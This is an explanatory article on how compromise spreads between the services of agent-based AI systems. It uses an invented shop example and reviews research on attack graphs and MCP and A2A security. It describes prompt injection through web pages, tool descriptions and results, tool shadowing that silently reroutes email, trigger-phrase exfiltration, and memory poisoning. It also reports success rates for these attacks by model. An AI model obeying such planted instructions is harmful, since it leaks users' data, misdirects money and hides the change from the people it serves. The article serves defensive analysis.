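# How a compromise spreads between the services of an AI system, and how to contain it

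## The components of an AI system and how one becomes compromised

An AI system that a company runs for its customers is usually a set of separately running programs, called components, that exchange messages. Some contain a language model that chooses what to do next, some offer the model functions such as searching or sending mail, and some are back-end services that the company already had. A component is compromised when an attacker can influence its outputs or actions against its owner's intent, whether or not the attacker can run code on it. Because components act on one another's messages, a compromise or its effects can pass from one to the next. This is called propagation. A compromised component's reach, also called its blast radius, is the set of components it can affect, directly or through others.

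### From microservices to agents

Building software out of many small services is older than language models. In the usual description of this style, from Lewis and Fowler's *Microservices* (2014), an application consists of small services that each run in their own process and communicate through a simple mechanism, often HTTP. The alternative is a monolith, where all the logic for a request runs in a single process and a small change means rebuilding and redeploying the whole application. With microservices, a team can replace the invoicing service without changing the search service.

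Two features of the style matter for security. Each service preferably manages its own database, so other services must request data from it. The network between services does little beyond delivering messages, so the receiving service handles the logic.

A system can run security checks at every boundary between its services. The US standards institute NIST lists the usual security features in *Security Strategies for Microservices-based Application Systems* (2019), including authentication and access management, secure communication protocols, security monitoring, and integrity checks when a new service joins. Such checks establish who is calling, whether the caller is allowed to, and whether anyone altered the message on the way. They leave the receiving code to interpret the message, which is reasonable as long as that code handles a fixed set of fields in a fixed way.

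An agent is a component in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling a tool or messaging another agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps state over several turns and pursues a goal through a sequence of actions. An agent needs other components to do this. A tool server provides functions for the agent to call. A memory store keeps notes from earlier conversations, because the model retains nothing between calls. A model gateway forwards agents' requests to the company that hosts the model, and usually holds the keys to that company's service so that the agents don't need them.

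### An example with eight components

Take an invented online shop whose customer-support system has eight components.

| Component | What it does | Credentials it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web reader (a tool server that an outside vendor runs) | Fetches a public web page and returns its text | None of the shop's |
| Ticket tool server | Reads and updates support tickets | Password to the ticket database, covering every customer |
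| Support agent | Reads tickets, looks things up, answers customers, hands money questions to the billing agent | Tokens for the three tool servers, the memory store, the gateway and the billing agent |
| Billing agent | Checks charges and orders refunds | Tokens for the payments service (refunds included), the memory store and the gateway |
| Shared memory store | Keeps notes that both agents write and read | Key to its own database |
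| Payments service | Looks up charges and issues refunds; contains no language model | The shop's key at its payment processor |
| Email tool server | Sends mail from the shop's support address | Key for the mail provider |
| Model gateway | Forwards both agents' requests to the model provider and returns the replies | The model provider's keys |

A customer writes that her kettle leaks, links to the manufacturer's recall notice and asks for a refund. The support agent fetches the ticket from the ticket server and any relevant notes from the memory store. It combines these with the shop's standing instructions and a list of the available tools, then sends the resulting text through the gateway to the model. The model returns a structured request to call one of the tools, the web reader, with the address of the recall page. The agent's program makes the call, appends the page to the earlier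 text, and sends all of it through the gateway again.

That loop repeats until the job is finished. On the next round, the model outputs a task for the billing agent, which is to refund the order because the recall is confirmed. The billing agent runs its own loop through the same gateway, looks up the charge at the payments service and orders the refund. The support agent then writes to the customer through the email server and saves a note that this kettle is under recall.

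Nothing has gone wrong so far, but a stranger's web page has been in the same text as the shop's own instructions. A summary of the page has reached an agent that can pay out money, and next week both agents may read a saved note based on it.

### The protocols that connect them

The support agent reaches its tool servers over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The application that contains the agent, called the host, creates one client for each of the three servers. According to the MCP architecture page, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers; the full history stays with the host. The web reader therefore receives information from the customer's ticket only if the agent includes it in a request. But the host combines the context from all its clients, including the three servers' replies,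 so the separation does much less to limit what a server's reply can cause elsewhere than to limit what the server can read.

The Model Context Protocol versioning page lists 2026-07-28 as the current revision. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated in November, moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the July revision made the protocol stateless by removing the opening handshake and the session identifier. Each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and client capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. Over HTTP, each request must also name its method and tool in the headers, so a traffic gateway can permit or refuse a call to the send-mail tool without parsing the body.

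That is a useful place for a rule, but it has two limits. Clients and servers may support several versions at once, so a request from an older client can arrive without the headers. The headers also give only the name of the tool, so a call prompted by an attacker's text has the same headers as a legitimate one.

Agent2Agent (A2A) links agents to each other, here the support agent and the billing agent. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Google launched the protocol in April 2025 and that the first stable specification followed in March 2026 with signed cards, which let an agent verify cryptographically whose card it is reading. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using both protocols,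 MCP for tools and A2A for agents.

The signature on an agent's card verifies the agent's identity, but not whether a particular message from it is safe to act on. The caller cannot easily check this because, as another Agentic AI Foundation article points out, A2A does not describe what the other agent does inside its own process. The support agent can see the task it sent to the billing agent and the result it got back, but not which notes the billing agent read in between.

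### How text compromises an agent

Attackers can take over any component by conventional means, such as a stolen password, a flaw in the server software, or a malicious library that someone installed. They can also take over an agent through prompt injection, which requires no access to the machine. A prompt injection is text in material a model reads that the model follows as an instruction, even though its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) never gave that instruction.

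Suppose the author of the page behind the customer's link has added a paragraph asking AI assistants to treat the recall as confirmed and have a different, more expensive order refunded. The web reader fetches the page correctly, and its reply has the right format, travels over an encrypted connection and comes from the expected server. The support agent appends the page to its text, and the model then outputs the task that the page's author asked for. The support agent is now compromised, although nobody has broken into anything.

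This can happen because a language model takes in the shop's instructions, the ticket and the web page as a single sequence of text. Developers mark the source of each part and train models to give the shop's instructions priority, but that priority is a learned tendency that sometimes fails, and no separate code enforces it.

The payments service, by contrast, receives an order number, an amount and a reason. A paragraph of commands in the "reason" field has no effect, because no line of the program turns that field into an action. Ordinary software does sometimes confuse data with commands. In SQL injection, for example, a database executes part of a user's input. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation so far, which is the main difference from ordinary microservices. Even when all the checks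 on NIST's list pass, a well-formed reply from an authenticated service can redirect the agent that reads it.

Web pages are only one source of such text. Chu describes a malicious MCP server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions, which the model reads before it calls any of the tools. In another of Chu's cases, an agent retrieves a document in a routine search, and the document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated conversation weeks later. Chu presents these as production incidents but describes them in general terms, without a company or a date, so they are better evidence of how such attacks work than of how often they happen.

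### Content, credentials, code and shared state

A compromised component can pass on four kinds of thing, and a measure that stops one of them may do nothing about the others.

Content is the most common means of compromise because these systems are built to pass text around. It can be a hostile instruction or a false statement. An instruction works only if a model follows it, whereas a false statement such as "recall confirmed" can equally well mislead a model or an employee, or trigger a rule in an ordinary program.

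An attacker who copies the billing agent's token for the payments service can call that service directly, without going through an agent. Many of these tokens are also easy to reuse. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge in their roadmap that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. Under the protocol's July revision, a server that needs to remember something between calls should now issue an explicit handle, which the model sees and passes back as an argument. If the server accepts that handle from anyone who presents it, the handle is in effect a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who holds it, and it sits in the model's context alongside text from untrusted web pages. An attacker doesn't always need to steal anything, since text that induces the billing agent to use its own token produces the same refund (a program misused in this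 way is called a confused deputy).

Malicious code gives an attacker the most access. It can reach everything its process can, so a malicious library inside the model gateway would expose the provider's keys and every prompt and reply from both agents. It spreads through shared packages and build systems, often to components that never exchange messages with each other.

Corrupted shared state is a false or hostile record in a place that several components read. In the example, that place is mainly the memory store, which the two agents share, whereas microservices usually each have their own database. A bad note can stay there for weeks, even after its source is disconnected. If the shop disconnects the web reader on Monday, the billing agent can still read a note that came from a web page when it runs on Thursday.

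### Telling a local compromise from one that spreads

A harmful result in a system with several agents does not prove that anything spread between them, because one agent might have done the same damage alone. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and proposes a test for whether a connection contributed to the harm. The tester runs the attack, removes the connection, runs the attack again, and checks whether the harm persists, changes in size or disappears. The paper defines this test for agents and other separately addressable participants, but it also applies to any link between components.

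All three results are easy to produce in the shop:

- The web page gets the support agent to mail a customer's ticket to a stranger. Testers cut the link to the billing agent and the mail goes out as before. The harm persists, so the billing agent had no part in it. Yang and colleagues' word for this is inherited.
- A false note in the memory store promises double refunds on kettles. Testers cut the billing agent off from the store. The support agent still repeats the promise to customers, but the billing agent no longer pays out on the strength of the note. The harm shrinks, which makes it interaction-amplified.
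- The web page leads to a refund on the wrong order. Without the link between the two agents there is no such refund. The harm disappears, and the label is composition-induced.

The answer always applies to one particular link. Cutting off the web reader would have prevented the first and third harms, which shows where the attack entered but not what happened afterwards. Models also vary from run to run, so the comparison has to use a rate over many runs.

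Removing the link in the refund case also stops the shop from paying honest refunds, so the false refund was certain to stop too. A fairer comparison is to give one agent the tools of both and repeat the attack, which Yang and colleagues recommend wherever an attack has a single-agent counterpart. Suppose 40 runs in 100 end in a false refund with two agents, and 40 in 100 with one. The hostile text did cross the link in the two-agent system, but splitting the work neither caused the problem nor made it worse, and on this evidence merging the agents would not fix it. If the single agent had paid the false refund in only 10 runs, the handoff itself would need fixing.

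Some harms, such as collusion between two agents or a rigged vote among several, exist only between agents, so removing agents makes no sense as a test. Yang and colleagues call these effects structurally multi-agent. Instead, testers have to keep the agents and vary how they are connected.

Few researchers run either comparison. The survey by Yang and colleagues includes 44 works whose main contribution is evaluation. Of these, 21 studied inherited or amplified effects, and only 6 of the 21 compared the system with a single agent. In 36 works (the two groups overlap), at least one effect had no meaningful single-agent counterpart, and 12 of the 36 included a comparison focused on the relation between agents. Detailed logs can't replace these comparisons, because researchers can use them to trace where hostile text travelled but not to tell which step the harm depended on. So in most of this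 literature, a high success rate for an attack on a multi-agent system is good evidence that the attack works but only weak evidence that it spread.

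## Mapping what a compromised component can reach

A tester can remove a link to see whether a harm goes away, but only if they know the link exists. In most running systems nobody has a full list of links, and a map of which components can influence which others provides one. The map also helps early in an incident, when the operator knows of one compromised component and has to decide which others to suspect.

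### Drawing the map

The procedure is short:

1. List every component, including those that vendors and other teams run.
2. Take the components two at a time. If a compromised A could change what B does or stores, draw an arrow from A to B.
3. Mark the arrow with what crosses it: content, a credential, code or shared state.
4. From each component in turn, follow the arrows until they lead to nothing new. The components collected on the way are its reach.

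Arrows point in the direction of influence, which is often opposite to the direction of the call. In the example shop, the support agent calls the web reader, which makes no calls itself. The page it returns goes into the text that the model reads, so the arrow runs from the web reader to the support agent. An arrow marked "credential" means that the first component holds a token that the second accepts as authority to act.

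A single refund request, followed from the text that comes in to the money and mail that go out, gives nine arrows.

| From | To | Mark | What a compromised sender could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web reader | Support agent | Content | Return a page with hostile instructions |
| Ticket server | Support agent | Content | Return a false or hostile ticket |
| Support agent | Memory store | Shared state | Save a false note |
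| Support agent | Billing agent | Content | Send a false refund task |
| Support agent | Email server | Credential | Order mail from the shop's address |
| Memory store | Billing agent | Shared state | Supply a false note |
| Billing agent | Payments service | Credential | Order a refund |
| Gateway | Support agent | Content | Replace the model's reply |
| Gateway | Billing agent | Content | Replace the model's reply |

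None of these is a code arrow, because none of the eight components installs software from another. A package that both agents import would need its own entry in the list.

The first round of arrows from the web reader adds the support agent. The second round adds the memory store, the billing agent and the email server, and the third adds the payments service. A fourth round adds nothing, so the web reader's reach is 5.

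| Start | Components it can affect | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web reader, ticket server or gateway | Support agent, memory store, billing agent, email server, payments service | 5 each |
| Support agent | Memory store, billing agent, email server, payments service | 4 |
| Memory store | Billing agent, payments service | 2 |
| Billing agent | Payments service | 1 |
| Email server or payments service | None | 0 each |

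The eight components have a total reach of 22, a mean of 2.75. The web reader ties for the largest reach, but an operator who ranked components by the secrets they hold would have put it last, because it holds none of the shop's credentials.

A count like this treats all components as equal. The billing agent has a reach of only 1, but the one service it can reach pays out money. Yang and colleagues point out that the impact of an attack depends on the authority an attacker can reach as well as on the number of participants. It helps to record the worst action available at each component next to its reach.

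The nine arrows also leave out some return traffic. Both agents read and write the memory store, so a fuller map adds arrows from the memory store to the support agent and from the billing agent to the memory store. The support agent also updates tickets, which adds an arrow from it to the ticket server. With these three arrows, the web reader and the gateway can each reach 6 components, the two agents, the memory store and the ticket server can each reach 5, and the mean number reached rises from 2.75 to 4. The billing agent, which could reach almost nothing before, can now reach most of the system. The one-way map is enough for following a single refund, and the calculations below use it.

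In larger systems, a few components probably account for most of the arrows. *The weakest link*, a study of 103 deployment files from open-source microservice projects, found that connections between services mostly follow a power law, meaning most services have few connections and a handful have very many. Private systems may differ, but the shop shows a similar pattern, with six of its nine arrows touching the support agent. A team with only an afternoon for mapping is best off starting with its most connected components.

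### Attack graphs

Security engineers drew such maps for computer networks long before there were AI agents. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, describe an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths through a system that end with the intruder achieving a goal. Red teams, specialists an organisation asks to attack it, used to draw these graphs by hand. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues automated the work in *Automated generation and analysis of attack graphs* (2002), because they considered drawing by hand tedious, error-prone and impractical beyond a hundred nodes.

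Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprint the paper, which credits Phillips and Swiler with a similar concept in 1998. In its worked example, two computers sit behind a firewall, and an intruder wants full control of the one that runs a database. A detector watches traffic between the computers and the internet, but not traffic between the two. For each of four kinds of attack step, the researchers wrote down what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can get into, then found which sequences of steps reach the goal without an alarm. In one sequence, the intruder takes over the first computer from outside, then, unseen by the detector, makes the second trust the first, logs in across that trusted link and raises the login to full control.

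Each node in this graph is a state of the entire network, including everything the intruder has gained so far. This makes the graph precise, but it also makes it grow fast. The small example had 101 reachable states and took about five seconds to compute. Adding two computers, four more kinds of attack step, and some vulnerabilities and firewall settings produced a graph of 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, which took two hours. The shop's map has one node per component, so it stays small, but it cannot show that a step needs two conditions at once.

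The paper also defines a complete defence. A set of attack steps is critical if preventing all of them leaves the intruder no path to the goal. A critical set is minimal if no smaller part of it is also critical, and minimum if no other critical set has fewer steps. A program can find a minimal set fairly quickly, but finding the minimum is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large graph. Sheyner and Wing settle for approximate answers in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the idea to agents with a dormant compromise and looks for minimal sets of controls that close all three routes it models.

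### The identity snowball

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) drops the states and keeps only machines, user accounts and groups of accounts. An arrow from one to another means that whoever controls the first can control the second. Whoever controls a machine can control the account of anyone logged in to it, and that account may have administrator rights on other machines, either directly or through a group. An attacker on one PC can therefore act as its logged-in user on every machine that user administers, find more people logged in there, and repeat the process with their accounts. The paper named this an identity snowball attack.

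The researchers mapped one organisation with 197,631 machines, using eight and a half days of logs from March 2007. From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, an attacker could have reached more than 1,000 others. The researchers computed this figure from the map, without carrying out an attack, on the pessimistic assumption that people keep logging in to the same machines. Under an assumption that favours the defender, in which a login leaves nothing to steal once it is over, an attacker starting from the median machine could still have reached over 1,000 others within four days.

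Their program searched for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. A reviewer rejected the changes that would stop people from doing their jobs, and the program learned from the rejections. Ten rounds took less than three hours and produced 1,745 acceptable changes. After those changes, only 41 of 1,000 starting machines still led to more than 1,000 others in the graph.

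Simpler rules did much worse with a comparable number of proposals. Withdrawing administrator rights from the most exposed groups left 503 such machines, restricting the most powerful accounts to a single machine each left 776, and doing both left 240. Each rule selects accounts or groups that look dangerous on their own, so it can miss an account that looks harmless on its own but lies on many paths.

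In 2009 Dunagan and colleagues knew of no such attack inside a large company. SpecterOps (2025) describes one: a group known as Storm-0501 stole one set of credentials after another until it controlled the victim's network and then its cloud accounts. SpecterOps is a security vendor with an interest in the subject, so its account is better evidence that these attacks happen than that they are common.

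### Maps for microservices and agents

*Attack graph generation for microservice architecture* (Ibrahim, Bozhinoski and Pretschner, 2019) treats each microservice as a computer on a network. Its tool reads the file that describes how an application's containers (isolated packages, each with one service and the software it needs) fit together. It then scans every container for known flaws and applies editable rules about what access an attacker needs to exploit each flaw and what access they gain by doing so. *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (2024) reports that the tool would not run fully because it depended on a discontinued operating system.

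Containers that never exchange a message can still affect each other if they run on the same machine. *Resource-aware Cyber Deception for Microservice-based Applications* (2023) draws an arrow between services that share a machine, to represent an attacker breaking out of a container. If the shop ran its email server and payments service on the same machine, an attacker could use a flaw in the email server to reach the payment key without going through the billing agent. A diagram of calls would not include that route. Insomni'hack's *KubeHound* (2024) presents a tool that finds such routes in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Its developers built it because existing audit tools listed findings without linking them.

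A scan for known software flaws will miss the arrow from the web reader to the support agent, because the attack can work even if neither program has such a flaw. *ATAG* (2025) adds rules for agent applications to MulVAL, an older tool that derives attack paths by applying if-then rules to facts about a system. A rule for the shop might be that if an attacker controls text that an agent reads, and the agent holds a token for a service, the attacker may be able to send a command to that service through the agent.

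A generated map can only be as complete as its rules. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) compared all the rules published by then with ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and found that they covered less than a quarter of it. The survey predates *ATAG*, but a missing arrow on a map may still mean only that nobody has written the rule for it.

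### Where the attacker starts

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions an attacker can hold. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, like the author of the recall page or the vendor that runs the web reader. A user-level attacker works through an interface the operator offers, like a customer writing a ticket. In the shop, external and user-level attackers both start with a reach of 5. A member attacker controls a participant, such as the support agent (reach 4) or the billing agent (reach 1). An infrastructure attacker controls a shared component, such as the gateway (reach 5) or the memory store (reach 2).

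Attackers who can reach the same components may not be equally dangerous. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page has to get a model to follow it, and may fail. An attacker who controls the gateway can write the model's replies and send the billing agent a finished refund order. Yang and colleagues add that attackers in the same position can differ in what they can change. An intruder who can only read the gateway's logs learns a lot about customers, but the gateway's two arrows on the map don't apply to that intruder. A map therefore needs to record what the attacker could change at each starting point.

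### Odds along a path

An attacker with administrator rights on a machine can almost always control it, but an attacker's text sways an agent only some of the time, so content arrows need probabilities. The probabilities in this example are invented. A hostile page compromises the support agent with probability 0.5. The compromised support agent passes the attack directly to the billing agent with probability 0.4. It may also save a false note, with probability 0.6, and a saved note later affects the billing agent with probability 0.5. Once affected by either route, the billing agent orders the false refund with probability 0.5.

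The route through memory works with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. At least one of the two routes into the billing agent works with probability 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.58. The whole attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.145. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.145)¹⁰, or about 0.79.

| Change to the shop | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
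| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.145 | 0.79 | above 0.999 |
| Remove the direct arrow from support agent to billing agent | 0.075 | 0.54 | above 0.999 |
| Filter pages so that half as many compromise the support agent | 0.073 | 0.53 | above 0.999 |
| Remove the direct arrow and the one from memory to billing agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the direct arrow roughly halves the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and so does the filter. Neither helps much against an attacker who can publish a hundred pages. Removing both arrows into the billing agent closes every path from the web reader to the payments service, however many attempts the attacker makes. Yang and colleagues make the general point that "local protection does not imply path closure". Even these two cuts don't protect against a compromised gateway, because the gateway has its own arrow to the billing agent.

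Making both cuts also stops the support agent from requesting legitimate refunds. To allow those requests, the shop would have to replace the arrows with something narrower than free text, such as an order number that a fixed program checks.

Invented probabilities can still help in choosing between fixes. In the network example that Longstaff and Wing reprint, the researchers made up the detection rates too, and calculated a 0.2 probability that the intruder would succeed undetected. Adding a second detector on the link between the two computers lowered that to 0.025, while putting it on the database computer instead lowered it only to 0.16. The gap between the fixes is wide enough to suggest where to put the detector, even though the 0.025 is not a forecast.

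Multiplying probabilities along a path assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful when both agents run on the same model. Yang and colleagues warn that shared models, prompts or sources can make agents' behaviour correlated. In an extreme case, half of all hostile texts would fool the model every time, in either agent, and the other half never would. Any text that fooled the support agent would then also fool the billing agent, so the probability of the last step would rise from 0.5 to 1. One attempt would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.58 × 1 = 0.29, double the earlier figure.

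The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds also changes. If the attacker uses the same text ten times, it cannot exceed 0.5, because a text that never works fails all ten times. With ten different texts, it is about 0.97. The figure of 0.79 could therefore be too high or too low, and only tests on the actual agents would show by how much.

The calculation also assumes that either route into the billing agent is enough on its own. If the agent acted only when the task and the note agreed, the attacker would need both, and the probability would fall from 0.58 to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, although the drawing would look the same.

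### Arrows that nobody drew

Suppose the support agent used to order refunds itself, before the shop had a billing agent, and its old token for the payments service still works. That adds an arrow from the support agent to the payments service. The reach table doesn't change, because the support agent could already affect payments through the billing agent. But removing both arrows into the billing agent no longer blocks the path to payments. If a compromised support agent used the old token half the time, one attempt would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 even after those two arrows were removed. On the map without the token, the probability was 0.145 before any arrows were removed.

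Dunagan and colleagues found that forgotten rights like these were among the easiest things to remove. Some people had changed jobs but kept administrator rights on their old servers. Others had given a large group access to a machine for one occasion and never revoked it. The researchers took their record of logins from the central server that grants them, because a compromised machine might misreport its own settings. The shop could likewise get the list of tokens that the payments service still accepts from the service itself, rather than rely on the agents' configuration.

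Tools added while the system is running are harder to map. An operator can connect another tool server at any time, and an agent may be able to find new partners or start helper agents by itself. Research offers little guidance on this. Of the 44 evaluation works in the survey by Yang and colleagues, 42 keep the set of participants fixed, and the other two allow only limited additions. Even ordinary containers change often enough to make a map outdated, and *CORAL* proposes a way to update their attack graph without rebuilding it after every change. For agents, the simplest remedy is to add a new tool's arrows to the map as part of approving the tool.

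Summaries cause a different problem because they can omit their sources. The support agent's note that a kettle is under recall doesn't include the address of the page it came from. The billing agent, and an investigator who reads its log, can see only that the note came from the shop's own memory store. Someone drawing the map from such logs may well mark the memory store as a trusted internal source and leave out its arrow.

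A map of components shows where text could travel, but an operator needs a record from the run itself to find out where a particular statement went. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a graph that combines the map and the record. One layer holds the agents' fixed capabilities, another holds the states that arise while they work, and edges connect the layers and link one agent to another. Of the 20 evaluations Yang and colleagues found that examined full execution traces, this paper's was the only one to report an explicit dependency graph.

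## Compromised tool servers and the other tools an agent uses

On the nine-arrow map, the shop's email server had a reach of 0 because it only carries out requests. But the server has to describe its send-mail tool before the support agent can use it, and the model reads that description together with the shop's own instructions. An attacker who controls the server can put hostile instructions in the description. This adds an arrow from the email server to the support agent, and from there the attacker can affect the memory store, the billing agent and the payments service. The email server's reach rises from 0 to 4, and the mean reach of the eight components rises from 2.75 to 3.25.

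### How one server affects calls to another

The web reader and the email server never exchange a message, but the support agent links them. When the agent's host connects to a server, the server returns the names, descriptions and arguments of its tools. The host puts the descriptions from all the servers into the model's context, along with the shop's instructions and, later, the result of every call. The model reads all of this before each call, so text from one server can affect a call to another.

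Suppose the vendor that runs the web reader turns hostile. The vendor has no token for the email server and no connection to it, but text from the web reader is in the model's context when the model fills in an email's recipient. If that text leads the model to choose the wrong recipient, the email server receives a well-formed request with a valid token from the shop's own agent, and sends the email. *Jumping the line*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, described the model in this position as a message relay between servers that the protocol is supposed to isolate.

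Data can leave by the same path. The web reader's vendor receives whatever the model writes in a call to it, so a hostile vendor can steal part of a customer's ticket just by getting the model to include it in a web address. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrated this kind of theft with a weather server and a banking server. The weather server could not query the banking server, but it could get the assistant to query it and pass on the answer.

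Data also moves between servers when nobody is attacking. *MCPHunt* (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and eight tool servers, planted recognisable fake secrets in their files, and checked whether an agent read a secret in one place and wrote it somewhere less trusted. The paper separates transfers the task required from those where the agent could have left the secret out. In the shop, a log that shows a customer's details going from the ticket server to the email server usually records a legitimate reply to that customer, so an investigator has to check the recipient and what the agent had read beforehand.

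### Instructions in descriptions

A tool's description can influence the model from the moment the host connects, even if the agent never calls the tool. Trail of Bits claimed in a tool description that the user's computer ran an unusual operating system and that every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix let anyone on the machine read and write to the user's home directory. The applications and models the company tested, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools.

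MCP's guidance is that users should consent before the agent calls a tool. This offers little protection here, because the agent never calls the malicious tool and the user approves a call to a trusted one.

Another security company, Invariant Labs, showed that one tool's description can change how an agent uses a specific trusted tool. For its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the company connected two servers to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. One server sent email, and the other added numbers. The adding tool's description gave a false technical reason for sending all email to one address. The agent sent every email there, even when the user had named a different recipient. It didn't mention the change, which was visible only in the arguments of the email call.

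Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The log of such an attack can consist entirely of calls to trusted tools, which makes the malicious server easy to overlook. An investigator at the shop would find a strange recipient in a call to the email server and might well examine that server first. The evidence would be in the tool descriptions the model read before the call, so the host needs to keep a copy of those too.

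Neither company published a success rate, so their experiments show only that the attacks can work. Both companies sell security services, which gave them a reason to pick striking examples.

An attacker can make a malicious tool description harder to catch by making the attack depend on a trigger phrase, which a short trial before connecting the server may never include. In Trail of Bits' later post *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the description instructs the agent to send the history away only after the phrase appears in the conversation. A common phrase such as "thank you" triggers the attack in many conversations, and a rarer one can limit it to the most valuable ones.

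### Instructions in results

A tool's result enters the agent's context only after the agent calls the tool, but the result can differ with each call, and its text may come from someone other than the server's operator.

Sometimes the attacker runs the tool server. *MCP-DPT* (2026) gives the example of a fake file-search tool whose result includes a hidden instruction to send a copy of every email the agent drafts to an outside address. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a real server that used its results similarly while posing as a to-do list service. The result of its tool for listing tasks contained an instruction to call its tool for adding tasks, supposedly to diagnose an error. The second tool then searched the computer for cryptocurrency wallet files and sent their contents to the attacker.

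In other cases the server is not compromised but passes on text written by an outsider, as the shop's ticket server does. The programmer Simon Willison describes a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks against Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider submits a support ticket containing instructions. An employee asks an AI assistant to process the ticket, and the assistant follows the instructions using the employee's permissions. It can then write internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

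*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) distinguishes between the system that supplies the instruction for such a theft, the one that holds the data, and the one through which the data leaves. In the Atlassian case, the ticket system supplied the instruction and was also where the data left. A company can configure each of its systems correctly and still lose data, because the agent connects them.

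If the servers are honest, the attacker must find a way to send the data out, such as an email tool or a ticket that outsiders can read. Many agents have one. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) cites figures from the security vendor Noma Security showing that half of the tool servers that can communicate externally are in a toolset that also takes in untrusted text and can access sensitive data. A malicious server doesn't need another way out, because its operator receives every argument the agent sends it.

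### How often the attacks work

*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, directly measured theft across servers by connecting one compromised server and several others to the same agent. The compromised server used a covert logging tool to collect data from the others. Across 360 interactions, the agent called the logging tool without a request from the user in 90.7% of cases, and the tool captured all the banking operations that involved other servers. The abstract does not name the models or host applications, so the rate is hard to apply to any particular system.

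Huang and colleagues ran a larger, more detailed test with 114 malicious servers. They identified 19 ways a server can cause harm through its descriptions, results, program code, stored resources or start-up configuration, alone or in combination. For each way, they built six servers, one for each of six goals, such as leaking data or installing a back door. They ran the servers in Cursor and Claude Desktop with five models, giving the agent ordinary requests such as booking a flight.

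Malicious code in a tool or in the configuration succeeded every time with every model, because neither host checked the code. Hostile text had mixed results. In the table, "host's tools" means the text got the model to misuse tools built into the host application, such as those for reading files or running commands. "Own tool" means the text got the model to call a second tool on the malicious server, whose code did the damage. Each figure covers 30 runs.

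| Host and model | Description, host's tools | Result, host's tools | Description, own tool | Result, own tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.0 | 56.7% | 53.3% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Cursor, DeepSeek 3.1 | 56.7% | 63.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Cursor, GPT-5 | 40.0% | 3.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 66.7% | 60.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 96.7% |
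| Claude Desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |

Huang and colleagues left out attacks between servers because, in their view, these mostly extend the same mechanism. The two "host's tools" columns are the closest to such attacks, because there the attacker misuses tools that somebody else wrote. Those attacks succeeded in up to two thirds of runs in Cursor and in none in Claude Desktop, a difference the researchers attribute to protections in the host application.

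Attacks that used a second tool on the malicious server did much better. Huang and colleagues attribute this to splitting the attack, so that the text asks only for a plausible-looking call and the harmful part is in code that the model doesn't see. The same effect probably helps the logging tool in the ICML study, whose 90.7% is within the 66.7% to 100% range in the "Description, own tool" column.

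Huang and colleagues conclude that models scrutinise tool results more than tool descriptions. When the attacks targeted the host's tools in Cursor, hostile text in results succeeded clearly less often than hostile text in descriptions against GPT-5 (1 run in 30, compared with 12 in 30) and Sonnet 4.5. The difference was small for Gemini 3.0 and Sonnet 4.0, and slightly reversed for DeepSeek 3.1. DeepSeek ignored hostile text in a result that also contained a legitimate answer, but tended to trust a result that contained only hostile text.

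How well a model resists hostile results in one host also doesn't reliably predict how well it will resist them in another. In Cursor, Sonnet 4.5 resisted them at least as well as Sonnet 4.0 on both routes in the table. In Claude Desktop, hostile results on the "own tool" route succeeded in 70% of runs with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 13.3% with Sonnet 4.0. All five models date from before November 2025, and the researchers expect the exact rates to shift as models and hosts change.

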